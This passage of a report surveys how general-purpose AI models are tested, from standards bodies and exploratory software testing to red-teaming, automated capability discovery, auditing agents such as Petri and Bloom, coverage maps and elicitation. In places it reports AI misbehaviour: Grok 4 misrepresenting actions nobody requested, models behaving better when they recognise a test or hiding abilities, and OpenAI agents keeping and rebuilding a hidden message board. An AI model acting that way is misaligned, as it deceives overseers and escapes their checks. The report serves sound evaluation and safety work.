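Khlaaf considers such models intractable to evaluate for this reason. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no certificate exists for a generic vehicle. Khlaaf proposes defining an operational design domain, as engineers do for self-driving cars, and assessing the risks of each intended use separately. The sample taxonomy has 17 areas of application, from law to conservation, before it divides up users or interfaces. This approach is workable for a company that builds one product on a model, but the model's developer would have to cover all 17 areas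 and any that the list leaves out.

The most serious dangers come from unintended uses. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit that AI companies support, describes how its members' safety policies address these uses through threat modelling, which means working out how a malicious person might cause harm with the model. Each scenario gives testers a user, a goal and a setting, much as a concept of operations would, but the goal is one they want to prevent. The forum also recommends measuring marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Testers can then assess the danger fairly concretely, but only in the scenarios they have imagined.

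### What standards bodies propose

Standards bodies have mostly avoided choosing between the three answers. NIST's 2025 outline starts from an organisation's own objectives, derives requirements from them and then selects methods. NIST acknowledges that large models generally can't be formally verified, and that evaluators can't make some requirements precise enough to verify. This approach suits a model's developer less well than it suits a hospital or bank that knows what it wants from a system.

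The Frontier Model Forum raised this in its comments that September. It contrasted general-purpose models with a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. Test requirements for such a classifier, as for the traffic signs, are relatively easy to write. The forum asked NIST for separate guidance on general-purpose models and for a clear distinction between a model and the system built around it. It offered its members' practices as a basis, which gives them an interest in the result, but the technical point is sound.

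CISA takes the opposite starting point: AI systems are software, so testing them must be a branch of software testing. The ISO/IEC 42119 series on AI testing partly follows this approach. Its first published document, from ISO (2025), applies an existing series of software testing standards to AI and uses the risks of a system to choose the tests. A list of risks can thus make up for some of what a specification leaves out, but testers still have to compile that list. Other parts deal with matters closer to general-purpose models:

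| Part of ISO/IEC 42119 | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation analysis, including formal methods and simulation | Second draft registered for formal approval in February 2026 |
| 7 | Red teaming | Project registered in April 2025, still in development in January 2026 |
| 8 | Quality of generative systems that answer text prompts with text | Still in development in January 2026 |

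The first draft of Part 3 went back to the committee in October 2025, according to ISO/IEC records. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), by the large testing company SGS, describes this part as meant to provide strong evidence that AI systems "behave as intended". For a general-purpose model, someone would first have to write down what the model is intended to do.

NIST's own standard has moved slowly. At the end of July 2026, NIST still listed only an outline for testing, although a companion project on documentation had reached a full public draft. In August the agency published a separate draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which gives organisations a four-stage method for building assessments around their own objectives. The first item NIST invited comments on was how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

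## What does exploratory software testing teach about testing models?

Software testers often lack a complete specification, and some have developed a method for working without one, called exploratory testing. The tester uses the result of one test to design the next instead of following prewritten steps. AI red-teaming works in much the same way. Exploratory testers have argued for about forty years over how to manage such a search and judge its findings, so model testers can learn from them.

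### Designing each test from the last result

Most accounts credit Cem Kaner, a software tester and professor, with coining the term "exploratory testing" in 1984. James Bach's *History of Definitions of ET* (2015) traces the first known use to Kaner's 1988 book *Testing Computer Software*, parts of which Kaner says he wrote in 1983. Bach, a consultant who did much to develop the approach, was teaching it by 1995 as learning, planning and testing at the same time. He and Kaner later settled on the definition "simultaneous learning, test design, and test execution". Kaner's *The Nature of Exploratory Testing* (2006) adds that testers have the freedom and the responsibility to keep making their work more valuable.

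In DevelopSense's *Where Do You Want To Go Today?* (2015), the tester Michael Bolton recalls a 2006 meeting where ten leading practitioners all accepted the definition of exploratory testing but disagreed about what it meant.

Kaner defends the approach by contrasting software with manufacturing. A factory inspector checks many copies of a trusted design for familiar faults, so repeating the same script on every copy makes sense. A software tester checks the design itself, and any fault in it affects every copy. Repeating one script only looks for the same design error again. Model testers are in a similar position, because all of a model's customers use the same weights.

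Kaner's main example is Telenova's 1984 office telephone system, which had 218 voice and data features. A stockbroker trying it out reported that phones crashed at random, often at busy times. The testers had exercised every line and branch of the code, and each function worked by itself. But when a caller on hold hung up, the phone failed to delete that caller's record from memory, which had room for 20 records. The phone cleared this memory whenever it should have been empty, so only a busy phone could accumulate the 21 records that caused a crash. Testers in the laboratory could put at most ten calls on hold, and they could not have caused the crash without already knowing about the fault.

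After the repair, Telenova built a simulator that fed long random sequences of events to the system's 100 phones. Programmers added checks that printed a warning when something looked wrong, and after each run the team investigated the warnings and fixed the problems it found. When few warnings remained, the team moved on to other features. Although a computer generated the events, Kaner calls this a classic case of exploratory testing because people kept changing the tests in response to what they learned.

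### The dispute with scripted testing

Advocates of scripted testing want the steps and expected results written down before anyone runs a test. *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues, 2014) lists some advantages: testers have an explicit result to compare with, they cover complicated relationships between functions systematically, and they can reuse the documents when the software changes. Exploratory testing depends more on the individual tester and is harder to repeat exactly, and managers may not know what the team has covered.

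James Bach's *Exploratory Testing is not “Experienced-Based” Testing* (2011) sharply criticises ISTQB, a body that certifies testers, for classing exploratory testing as an experience-based technique. Bach argues that every technique benefits from experience, and that exploratory testing is a way of carrying out any technique. He is right about the classification, since a tester can probe the limits of an input field either by following a script or by improvising. He is less fair when he portrays his opponents as wanting to remove human judgement from testing.

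In practice, most testing mixes scripted and exploratory work. Bach and Kaner came to describe the two as ends of a scale, and in 2015 Bach dropped the term "exploratory testing" from his method because he thought all testing was exploratory to some degree.

### Session-based test management

James Bach's brother Jonathan worked on the managers' complaint. In 2000 the two were leading a team that tested a large product for a demanding client, without any predefined procedures. Jonathan needed to know every day what the team had tested and found, but some testers gave detailed accounts and others said little more than that they had tested things. Jonathan Bach (2000), in *Session-Based Test Management*, describes the brothers' solution, which has five steps:

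1. The test manager or a tester writes a charter, a sentence or two on what to test or which problems to look for.
2. A tester works on that charter for about 90 minutes without email, meetings or calls. The tester may leave the charter to follow up something that looks important, which Bach calls opportunity testing.
3. The tester fills in a session sheet with notes, bugs, open questions and data files. The sheet also gives rough shares of time for testing, investigating bugs and setting up.
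4. The tester and the manager go through the sheet in a short debrief, covering what happened, what the session achieved, what got in the way, what remains to be done and how the tester feels about it.
5. A program checks the sheets for errors and combines them into tables, which show the number of sessions by product area, tester and day.

Bach prints one of his own sheets as an example. On 30 May 2000 he spent a short session on the View menu of a map program, with a charter to analyse its functions and report areas of risk. He found that the program prompted for the second CD when it was already in the drive, and that zooming in quickly made street names disappear. He wrote under open questions that he didn't know which details should appear at which zoom level. His estimates of how he spent the time add up to 110%, so the metrics are approximate.

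They are still useful for planning. Bach imagines a team that can run 200 more sessions in the four weeks before release. If the product has 25 main areas and the developers deliver two new builds a week, each area gets one session per build. A manager who wants more sessions for one area has to take them from another or find more time.

Bach reports that when he and his brother tried doing without debriefs, the session sheets got worse and the metrics became meaningless. He also acknowledges that a persuasive tester could mislead the manager, and that one tester may achieve far more in a session than another. The tables measure effort, so ten sessions on the View menu don't show that the menu works.

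### Judging results without a specification

James Bach had no specification for the map program's zoom levels, but he still recognised two bugs. He and Bolton explain such judgements with a list of consistency heuristics, rules of thumb for noticing that a product conflicts with something it ought to match. On his DevelopSense site, Bolton sets out the original eight: the product's history, the organisation's image, comparable products, claims about the product, users' desires, other parts of the same product, its purpose, and the law. He and Bach later added external standards, knowledge of the world, and whether anyone can explain the behaviour. They also added resemblance to familiar problems, for which a match, rather than a conflict, suggests a problem.

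Each heuristic is a partial oracle, and its verdict can be wrong. Some of the heuristics work much less well for a general-purpose model, as these invented cases show:

| Testers compare the product with | Warning sign in a map program | Warning sign in a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Its history | The new version omits a street that the old one drew | The new model fails sums that its predecessor solved |
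| Claims about it | The manual promises 14 zoom levels and the program has 12 | The model denies being an AI, against its published constitution |
| Comparable products | Rival programs show a motorway that is missing here | Rival models refuse a request that this one carries out |
| Its purpose | Drivers cannot follow the map | Hard to name, because people use the model for almost anything |
| What the team can explain | Nobody can explain why a label disappears | Hard to name, because nobody can fully explain ordinary answers either |

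Kaner likes the list but doubts that it helps people design tests. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, he reports that his students memorised the heuristics and recited them in exams that asked for oracles a computer could apply. He prefers to teach narrow checks based on the work of Doug Hoffman, another tester. For example, an American ZIP code must have five or nine digits, so a program that prints one with seven has a bug. Such a check misses most faults, but a computer can run it a million times.

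He also questions whether the list describes how testers think. He cites psychological experiments in which people explained their judgements with rules that they often failed to follow. The similarity of a new case to earlier ones predicted their decisions better than those rules did. If the same is true of testers, a list cannot fully replace having seen many faults. Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius studied that kind of knowledge directly in *The Role of the Tester's Knowledge in Exploratory Software Testing* (2012). They filmed 12 sessions in four organisations while the testers thought aloud, and concluded that knowledge of the field, the system and its customers helps to explain why exploratory testing works.

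### Experiments on exploratory and scripted testing

The same three researchers published the first controlled comparison in 2007. *Are Test Cases Needed?* (Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013) describes it in detail and adds a replication. In the original experiment, 79 master's students tested jEdit, an open-source text editor that contained both real defects and ones the researchers had planted. Each student did one 90-minute session with test cases they had written beforehand and one without any test cases. Afzal and colleagues later used the same editor with 46 students and 24 professional testers from three companies. Each person used only one approach, and those assigned to scripted testing had to write their test cases within the 90 minutes.

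| Experiment | Participants | Valid defects per person, exploratory | Valid defects per person, scripted | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 79 students | 7.04 | 6.37 | Twice as many with scripts |
| 2013 replication, no time limit on sessions | 51 students | No significant difference | No significant difference | More with scripts |
| 2014 | 46 students, 24 professionals | 8.34 | 1.83 | No significant difference |

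The difference in the 2007 experiment was not statistically significant (p = 0.088). But the students spent an average of seven hours writing their test cases, so scripted testing took 8.5 hours in total, compared with 1.5 for exploratory testing. Afzal and colleagues found that exploratory testers detected 292 defects and scripted testers detected 64. The exploratory group also found 30 of the hardest defects, which appear only when a tester combines three or more inputs, while the scripted group found two.

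Much of that gap probably comes from the time limit. Writing documents leaves people less time to test, and in a single session they have no chance to benefit from reusing what they wrote. The result is most relevant to teams that have little time to test new software, as is often the case when people test a model shortly before release.

Bolton advocates exploratory testing, but in DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency* he objects that most of the students behind the 2007 result were novices and that they could not use what they learned in one round of testing to plan another. He also notes that the paper mentions no specific training in exploratory testing. According to Itkonen and Mäntylä's later account, the students had been taught the approach, but only about a fifth had ever tested software professionally. Even so, the professionals in the 2014 experiment did not find significantly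 more defects than the students.

In every experiment, the testers had something to compare the results with. Both groups in the 2014 study had the editor's user guide, which told them what the program should do. The researchers also had a list of the defects they had planted, so they could see which of these each group had missed. Nobody has such a list of a model's unknown abilities. The experiments are good evidence that skilled people can search well without a script, but weaker evidence about how well they can search without a specification.

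### Red-teaming language models

An early, large AI red-teaming exercise resembled exploratory testing with a broad charter. Deep Ganguli and other researchers at Anthropic asked 324 crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with language models and try to make them behave badly (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). The workers chose their own topics. At each turn the model produced two replies, and the worker continued from the more harmful one. Afterwards the worker rated how successful the attempt was.

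The result was a collection of 38,961 attempts on models of three sizes, with and without various safety measures. Models trained on human preferences became harder to provoke as they grew, but plain models showed no such trend. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attempts, so the collection reflects the ideas of a fairly small group. The company left workers to judge what counted as harm, without giving them a detailed definition. Other people who reviewed a sample of the conversations often disagreed about whether an attempt had succeeded.

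In *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), Stephen Casper and colleagues made defining harm a stage of the search. In one experiment, to find out when OpenAI's GPT-3 would produce false statements, they first explored by collecting a large and varied sample of its output. To establish a criterion, they had people label 20,000 statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither, and trained a classifier on the labels. They then exploited the criterion by running an automated search for prompts that would make GPT-3 produce statements the classifier marked as false.

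The middle stage produces a test oracle after people have seen what the model does, which reverses the order in the V-model. Casper and colleagues argue that this makes the criterion fit the model better than one borrowed from elsewhere. But the criterion can only reflect what the exploration found. If a model can do something dangerous that never appears in the sample, nobody labels it and the classifier isn't trained to recognise it.

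In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues draw on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team. They advise testers to start with what a system can do and where people will use it, then work out what could go wrong. They also distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking, because a benchmark measures a harm that somebody has already defined, whereas a red team can find a new one. They use automation to try more cases but still rely on people for specialist knowledge, cultural understanding and emotional judgement. When the team examined how a chatbot responded to users in distress, for example, it needed experts in psychology and medicine to help decide what a good response would be.

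### What carries over to trained models

The way exploratory testing is organised also works well for testing models. A red team can write a charter around a threat, such as a criminal who wants help with fraud, and give a specialist a fixed amount of time to pursue it. Session notes let a colleague repeat a finding, and a debrief lets the team change its plan the same day. Itkonen and Mäntylä also cite a review which found that combining different testers reveals more faults than combining different techniques. If that holds for models too, a company would find more faults by adding people with new backgrounds than by giving the same 50 people another method.

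Session counts are harder to apply to models. Jonathan Bach could divide 200 sessions among 25 product areas because the product had menus and functions he could list. Users of a general-purpose model mostly see an empty text box. A red team can count its sessions by type of threat, but a threat missing from its list won't appear in the tables as untested.

A finding also means something different in model testing. A software bug departs from an intention, even if nobody wrote the intention down. Telenova, for example, did not need a written requirement that phones should not crash when callers hang up. An unexpected ability to write exploits may not conflict with any intention, since it can be consistent with the maker's claims about coding and with what users want. Testers might discover that the ability is new by comparing the model with an earlier one, but they would still need to judge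 separately whether it is harmful before calling it a problem. Their report therefore has to explain who could misuse the ability and under what conditions they observed it, whereas a bug report can simply point to the conflict with what was intended.

Repairing a model also differs from repairing ordinary software. Telenova's engineers traced the crashes to the records of callers on hold and changed that code. Some faults in AI products can be fixed in the same way. Microsoft's team found a security flaw in a video-processing product that came from an outdated software component, which developers can replace. The team also tested an image generator with prompts about bosses and secretaries that didn't mention gender, and found that it tended to draw the bosses as men and the secretaries as women. That tendency isn't in any line of code. Developers can change the training data, train the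 model further or add a filter, but they then have to test widely, because further training can alter unrelated behaviour. Training the model to refuse may also leave the capability in place, so a refusal of the original prompt doesn't show that the repair worked.

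## How do testers search for abilities nobody specified?

A human red team can follow up a strange result within minutes, but it can hold only a limited number of conversations. Researchers have therefore begun to automate the search by having one model test another. Without requirements to test against, testers need another way to choose what to try, and a way to judge whether the result shows an ability. The main methods differ mostly in how they do these two things.

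### Automated Capability Discovery

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, gave both roles to language models. In their method, ACD, one model acts as the scientist and invents tasks for another, the subject. The same model can play both parts. The loop works like this:

1. Start an archive of task families with trivial examples, such as repeating "Hello, world!". A family contains two similar tasks, their instructions and a scoring function, all written in Python.
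2. Show the scientist some earlier families and ask for an interestingly new one.
3. Run the subject on the draft and show the scientist the result. The scientist can revise the family up to five times to correct errors or change the difficulty.
4. Find the five most similar families in the archive and ask GPT-4o whether the new one differs enough from them. Discard it if not.
5. Let the subject attempt the tasks five times. Code scores answers that it can check, and a judge based on GPT-4o scores the rest. The subject passes if at least 60% of its attempts succeed.
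6. Add the family and its result to the archive, and return to step 2.

The scientist's instructions call for tasks that might reveal surprising abilities or failures, without naming a field. *AC/DC*, a later method from *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), reuses these instructions almost word for word.

Lu and colleagues ran the loop for 5,000 rounds with each of three pairs of models, all from 2024:

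| Scientist | Subject | New task families | Clusters of similar families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

The first run cost $450, or about 34 cents for each family it kept. GPT-4o passed every family in the clusters on legal drafting and recipes, but only 54.8% of those in advanced mathematics. Code can rarely check a contract or a recipe, so the perfect scores probably depend heavily on the GPT-4o judge.

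Some of the failures were surprisingly basic. Asked to start from 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12. In another task, it reversed and capitalised the words of a sentence but skipped the last step, replacing "dog" with "cat".

The highlighted successes are less convincing. Lu and colleagues describe a logic puzzle about five houses as a new variant of Einstein's riddle that they could not find online. But its clues, printed in their appendix, are those of the Zebra Puzzle, which *Life International* magazine published in 1962, so GPT-4o may well have learned the answer in training. In a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o had to describe a solid from three views, and it contradicted itself by describing a plain pyramid with a height of 3 units and a total height of 5. In another success, the task was to create a language for the Resonants, a species that uses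 echolocation, but the printed reply describes a different species called the Chromavores.

The last case looks like a mix-up between the two tasks in one family. A mix-up would also explain a highlighted failure in which the instructions ask for a cipher made of colour words and the reply uses ten animal names. Anyone can check the arithmetic error, but noticing what is wrong with these other examples takes careful reading.

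### How far can the ACD judge be trusted?

To check the scoring, Lu and colleagues paid people with experience of language models to review tasks from the first run. The reviewers found 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic judge's verdicts on the answers matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would mean complete agreement. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that were right with the share of right answers that the judge accepted.

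The automatic judge and the reviewers agreed less on tasks that the reviewers rated very difficult. As difficulty rose, the automatic pass rate hardly changed, while the pass rate according to the reviewers fell steeply. The reviewers had at most two minutes per task, so their verdicts on the hardest tasks are not a reliable standard either. The judge also rejected a correct volume for a truncated cone and the correct solutions to a quadratic equation, possibly because the program misread the form of the answers.

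Picking out the important results was harder still. Reviewers marked about 37% of the tasks as surprising, far too many for surprise to serve as a filter. When the researchers asked the model to predict which results people would find surprising, it flagged some trivial successes and missed some odd failures. The researchers therefore chose the examples by hand. They recommend using ACD alongside existing safety tests, not in place of them.

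After 5,000 rounds, GPT-4o still accepted about a fifth of its own new proposals as interestingly new, so the search had not run out of tasks. Three shorter runs from different random starting points covered similar ground, which Lu and colleagues take as evidence that the model has a stable "capability signature". But when Claude replaced GPT-4o as scientist, it gave the same subject tasks on quantum-inspired biology and the design of alien languages. The signature therefore depends at least partly on the scientist, so the researchers suggest using several.

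### Auditing agents

ACD mainly asks what a model can do. Auditing agents look for what it tends to do, and usually for something unwanted. The best-known is Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025. An audit has four steps:

1. A person writes a seed instruction, which describes a scenario and what to probe in it.
2. An auditor model plays the user and makes up the output of any tools, over many turns. It can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach.
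3. A judge model scores the transcript for qualities such as deception or cooperation with misuse.
4. People read the transcripts that stand out, and revise seeds that led to unrealistic or uninformative conversations.

The launch post, Anthropic's *Petri*, describes a pilot that tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds. Two auditor models ran all 181 seeds on each target, and three judges scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, then new, had the best results overall. In transcripts from xAI's Grok 4, the testers found that the model repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned. A fixed questionnaire would probably have missed the deception, because it appeared only after the auditor followed up on the action.

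The scores are useful for comparing models, but they do not measure how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic points out that they depend on how many seeds could provoke the behaviour, and that this number is largely arbitrary. The developers suggest trying draft seeds on older models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because these misbehave more readily. This quickly shows whether a seed works, but it could bias the choice of seeds towards kinds of misbehaviour that older models already showed.

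Models may also recognise an audit and behave better than usual. The Petri team rewrote its seeds and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for revision. Among Claude models, the two changes together produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often the target mentioned being tested. The team has no firm evidence yet on how much they reduce unspoken awareness of being tested. The more realistic scenarios also hid the opportunities for misconduct so well that some models missed them, so a lower rate of unrequested action is not necessarily an improvement.

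In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit evaluator (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Petri's third version, released at the same time, has an add-on called Dish that can run an audit with the system prompt and scaffold the model would have in real use. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI made it a major part of its tests of whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

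### From finding a behaviour to measuring it

Testers who find a behaviour usually want to know how common it is. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures this. A researcher writes a description of the behaviour, and one model works out what the description covers. The pipeline then generates many scenarios, plays them out with the target and scores each from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of scenarios that score at least 7. Petri 3.0 includes Bloom, so testers can measure how common a behaviour is after finding it with Petri.

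Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten models, each given hidden instructions to show a quirk. Bloom clearly separated nine of them from the ordinary model. The tenth had been told to promote itself, and when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much. Claude Opus 4.1, the best judge, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly in response to that model's mistakes, which probably helped it.

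The results depended heavily on which model played out the scenarios. For example, one planted quirk was a gradual increase in pep, or cheerfulness. When GPT-5 played out the scenarios, the quirky model scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary one, compared with about 6 points with the other models. A tester who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the quirk was hardly there.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains models to do the search instead of relying on prompts alone. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues choose a target behaviour, such as a false statement, and train an investigator model to write prompts that produce it. Repeated rounds of training push the investigator towards strategies it has not used. The resulting prompts succeeded on every item in a subset of a standard collection of harmful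 requests. The method can find unexpected ways to produce a behaviour, but someone must first specify which behaviour to look for.

These tools are less suited to finding abilities. In a standard Petri audit, the auditor makes up the tools' outputs, so an exploit can appear to work without working on any real computer. This is acceptable when testing whether the model would try an exploit, but testing whether it can succeed requires a real program to attack. When a model recognises a test, testers searching for bad behaviour worry mainly that it will behave better than usual, while those searching for abilities worry mainly that it will perform worse than it could.

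### Coverage maps

Neither ACD nor Petri starts with a map of what it ought to cover. In Foretellix's *Coverage-Driven Alignment*, Yoav Hollander proposes to supply one with coverage-driven verification, his method of systematic sampling, which engineers already use on self-driving cars. A car trained as a single network has no separate modules to check, so engineers divide up the situations it might meet instead, by weather, type of road and the behaviour of other drivers. Applied to a model's conduct, the procedure is as follows:

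1. Choose the dimensions that seem to matter. Hollander suggests six to begin with: the type of temptation, what the model knows, complicating factors, the model's role, the severity of the outcome, and the principle at stake.
2. Cross some of the dimensions to form buckets, such as "profit" with "AI chief executive".
3. Generate test runs for each bucket, and choose the values of all the other dimensions at random.
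4. Check each run automatically. For each bucket, record how often the tests exercised it relative to the plan, and how often the model failed.
5. When a run fails, vary its details to find out how far the problem extends.
6. Refine the map by splitting buckets, changing their weights or adding dimensions, and repeat.

Testing every combination of values quickly becomes impractical. If each of the six dimensions had five values, there would be 15,625 full combinations. Crossing only two dimensions at a time would give 375 buckets, and each run would count towards 15 of them, one for each pair of dimensions.

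Hollander illustrates the record with three buckets and invented numbers:

| Bucket | Failure rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| An AI chief executive tempted by profit | 0.5% | 23% |
| An AI assistant tempted to preserve itself | 1.1% | 100% |
| An AI researcher tempted by reputation | 5.2% | 95% |

Suppose the team planned 1,600 runs for each bucket. The first row then represents 2 failures in 368 runs, the second 18 in 1,600 and the third 79 in 1,520. The AI chief executive has the lowest observed failure rate, but with so few runs its true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.1% and 2%, so the team can't conclude that it is safer than the assistant. That bucket needs more runs. The third bucket has had nearly all its planned runs and clearly has a problem, so the team should look for what distinguishes its 79 failures from its other runs. If most of them involve a researcher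 who is about to publish, for example, the team adds a dimension for deadlines.

The average failure rate across all 3,488 runs in the table is 2.8%, which doesn't describe any of the three buckets well. A coverage map can contain an empty bucket, which shows the team something it had thought of but not yet tested. ACD's clusters can look like a coverage map, but none of them can be empty, because the researchers drew them afterwards around the tasks the scientist happened to propose.

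Hollander, Foretellix's co-founder, introduces the post as an argument for importing a method, not a result, and says that applying the method to AI rests on analogy. One of his two main reservations is that nobody knows the right dimensions for the map in advance, and some faults stay hidden until somebody adds a dimension. For an AI chief executive, the list of dimensions could grow without limit, because every kind of business and every strategy brings new ones. Hollander suggests building a separate map for each kind of business, or organising the map by how harm comes about, but he considers the problem unsolved and perhaps the hardest of all.

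The other reservation is that a failure rate is less useful when an adversary can choose the situation. A car that fails in one situation in a million may be acceptable if situations arise more or less by chance, but someone who knows which situation it is can cause the failure every time. The same applies to a model that is already misaligned and looks for cases the checks do not cover. Hollander therefore expects the method to work best on models that mostly behave well and fail in unusual cases. Randomising the details of a test can make it harder for a model to tell testing from real use, but he calls this an arms race. Randomising also does not help if a model hides its abilities everywhere, so he suggests testing conduct and performance together.

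### Search by mass trial

Testers can also search by trying a large number of tasks, if the results are easy enough to check. Suppose a developer gives a new model 4,000 open mathematics problems, with a single prompt for each. This is a search for capabilities because nobody has specified which problems the model should be able to solve.

The developer does not need a model to propose the tasks, since mathematicians have already posed plenty of problems, though using these limits the search to questions they thought worth asking. The developer can ask for each proof in Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program then checks the steps, and this oracle makes the search practical. It is as dependable on a problem that has been open for fifty years as on an easy one, whereas the ACD judge was least dependable on the hardest tasks.

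When successes are rare, a larger share of the answers a weak judge accepts will be wrong. If the model solves 400 of the 4,000 problems, a judge that accepts every correct solution and 10% of the 3,600 failed attempts will pass 760 answers, 360 of them wrong. Experts would have to read all 760 to find the real results, and refuting a wrong proof by a good model can take days. With a proof checker, people only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, which is usually much quicker than checking the proof.

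Anthropic could test Mythos Preview on thousands of entry points into open-source programs for a similar reason. A crash is easy to detect automatically, and so is complete control of a program if the test sets a suitable target. Testers can therefore run thousands of attempts in mathematics and hacking and trust most of the results. No similar automatic check exists for whether a model can talk someone out of their savings or run a political campaign, although these abilities may matter as much for safety.

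### Blind spots of the proposer and the judge

ACD could hardly have found an ability like Mythos Preview's, even if it had tested that model. Each task is one question and one answer of at most 1,000 tokens, and the instructions forbid internet and file access. These precautions are sensible when a model writes the test code, but they rule out an attack that takes hours of trial and error. The archive would have filled up with tasks such as riddles and recipes, and nothing in it would have shown that an ability was missing.

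Having more models and people propose tests helps to some extent. Claude suggested tasks that GPT-4o did not, and Anthropic invites outsiders to contribute seeds to Petri. But language models learn from much of the same text, so they probably share some blind spots. Hollander recommends looking for ideas outside the test team's imagination. Testers of self-driving cars read public accident databases, and he thinks testers of an AI chief executive could do the same with antitrust cases and governance scandals.

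The judge can miss things for similar reasons. In ACD's first run, GPT-4o generated the tasks, attempted them, decided which were new and judged many of the answers. In Foretellix's *V&V takes on “Pacing the frontier”* (August 2026), Hollander warns that a judge related to the model it checks may overlook the same things as that model, even if the two never communicate. He suggests using a judge from a different developer and paraphrasing the material before it reaches the judge.

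Sometimes there is no judge for the relevant behaviour. The same post recounts how agents at OpenAI had used a hidden message board inside an internal software repository since early May. OpenAI wiped the board in July without knowing what it was, and the agents rebuilt it within days. Hollander attributes the long delay in recognising the board to the lack of any check for message boards. He adds that experienced verification teams spend much of their effort estimating how much behaviour their checks don't cover, and that AI developers mostly do not.

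Such gaps make it hard to decide when to stop testing. In ordinary engineering, as Hollander explains in his July post for Foretellix, testers who stop finding new faults may have reached an acceptable level of risk, or their method may be unable to find the faults that remain. A very capable model may also have adapted to the tests. He suggests running new tests on saved copies from earlier in training, because a model would have to learn to deceive gradually, and its deception should be easier to catch before it is fully learned.

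## How much does a test result depend on how hard testers try?

When GPT-4o failed a task in the ACD experiments, it may have lacked the ability, or it may have needed better tools or more room to work than the test allowed. Elicitation is the effort to make a model show what it can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test elicited and the performance better elicitation would produce. Nobody can measure the whole gap for an ordinary model, because nobody knows what the best possible elicitation would produce, but researchers can measure how much a score changes when they try harder.

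### Six ways to raise a score

Testers can get more out of the same model in six main ways:

- With a better prompt, they can state the goal more clearly or ask the model to plan and check its work. Writing out intermediate steps often helps, because the model can use each step in working out the next.
- A scaffold can split a task into parts, keep notes and return error messages to the model, which can then correct a mistake instead of ending on it.
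- Tools make up for particular weaknesses. A Python interpreter does exact arithmetic, and a search engine supplies facts that the model never learned.
- Fine-tuning, a small amount of further training on good answers, can bring out an ability that the model does not normally use. It changes the weights, but usually too little to teach a complex skill from nothing.
- A larger token budget gives the model more room to reason, run experiments and recover from dead ends.
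- Repeated attempts help because a model's answers vary from run to run. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a task 10% of the time will solve it at least once in 20 attempts 88% of the time, which is useful to anyone who can tell which attempt worked.

The combined effect can be large. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

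Testers can also go too far and supply the capability themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model has a capability if it shows it in response to some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not effectively provide the capability. If the task is to translate single French words, testers may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but they may not paste in a French–English dictionary. It is harder to decide whether tools such as web search provide the capability. For safety purposes this distinction often matters less, since a criminal can use the answer whether it came from the model or the search engine.

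### Project Naptime

An early example of a large elicitation gap comes from security testing. Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024), a suite of tests for language models, included small programs with security flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on one class of these tests. Meta's researchers concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt hacking.

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, gave the same model the same tasks and reported a score of 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten. Meta's researchers had shown the model a whole program and required a single final answer with no reasoning. Glazunov and Brand built a scaffold, Naptime, that gave the model up to 16 steps to reason at length, look through the code, run Python scripts and use a debugger. A program then checked whether the answer worked.

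Most of the gain came from this richer environment. When Glazunov and Brand repeated Meta's prompt 20 times, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose only from 0.02 to 0.20. The prompt's wording made a large difference for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored 0.26 over 20 attempts with Naptime and 0.72 after the researchers added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime, partly because smaller models struggled to use several tools in sequence.

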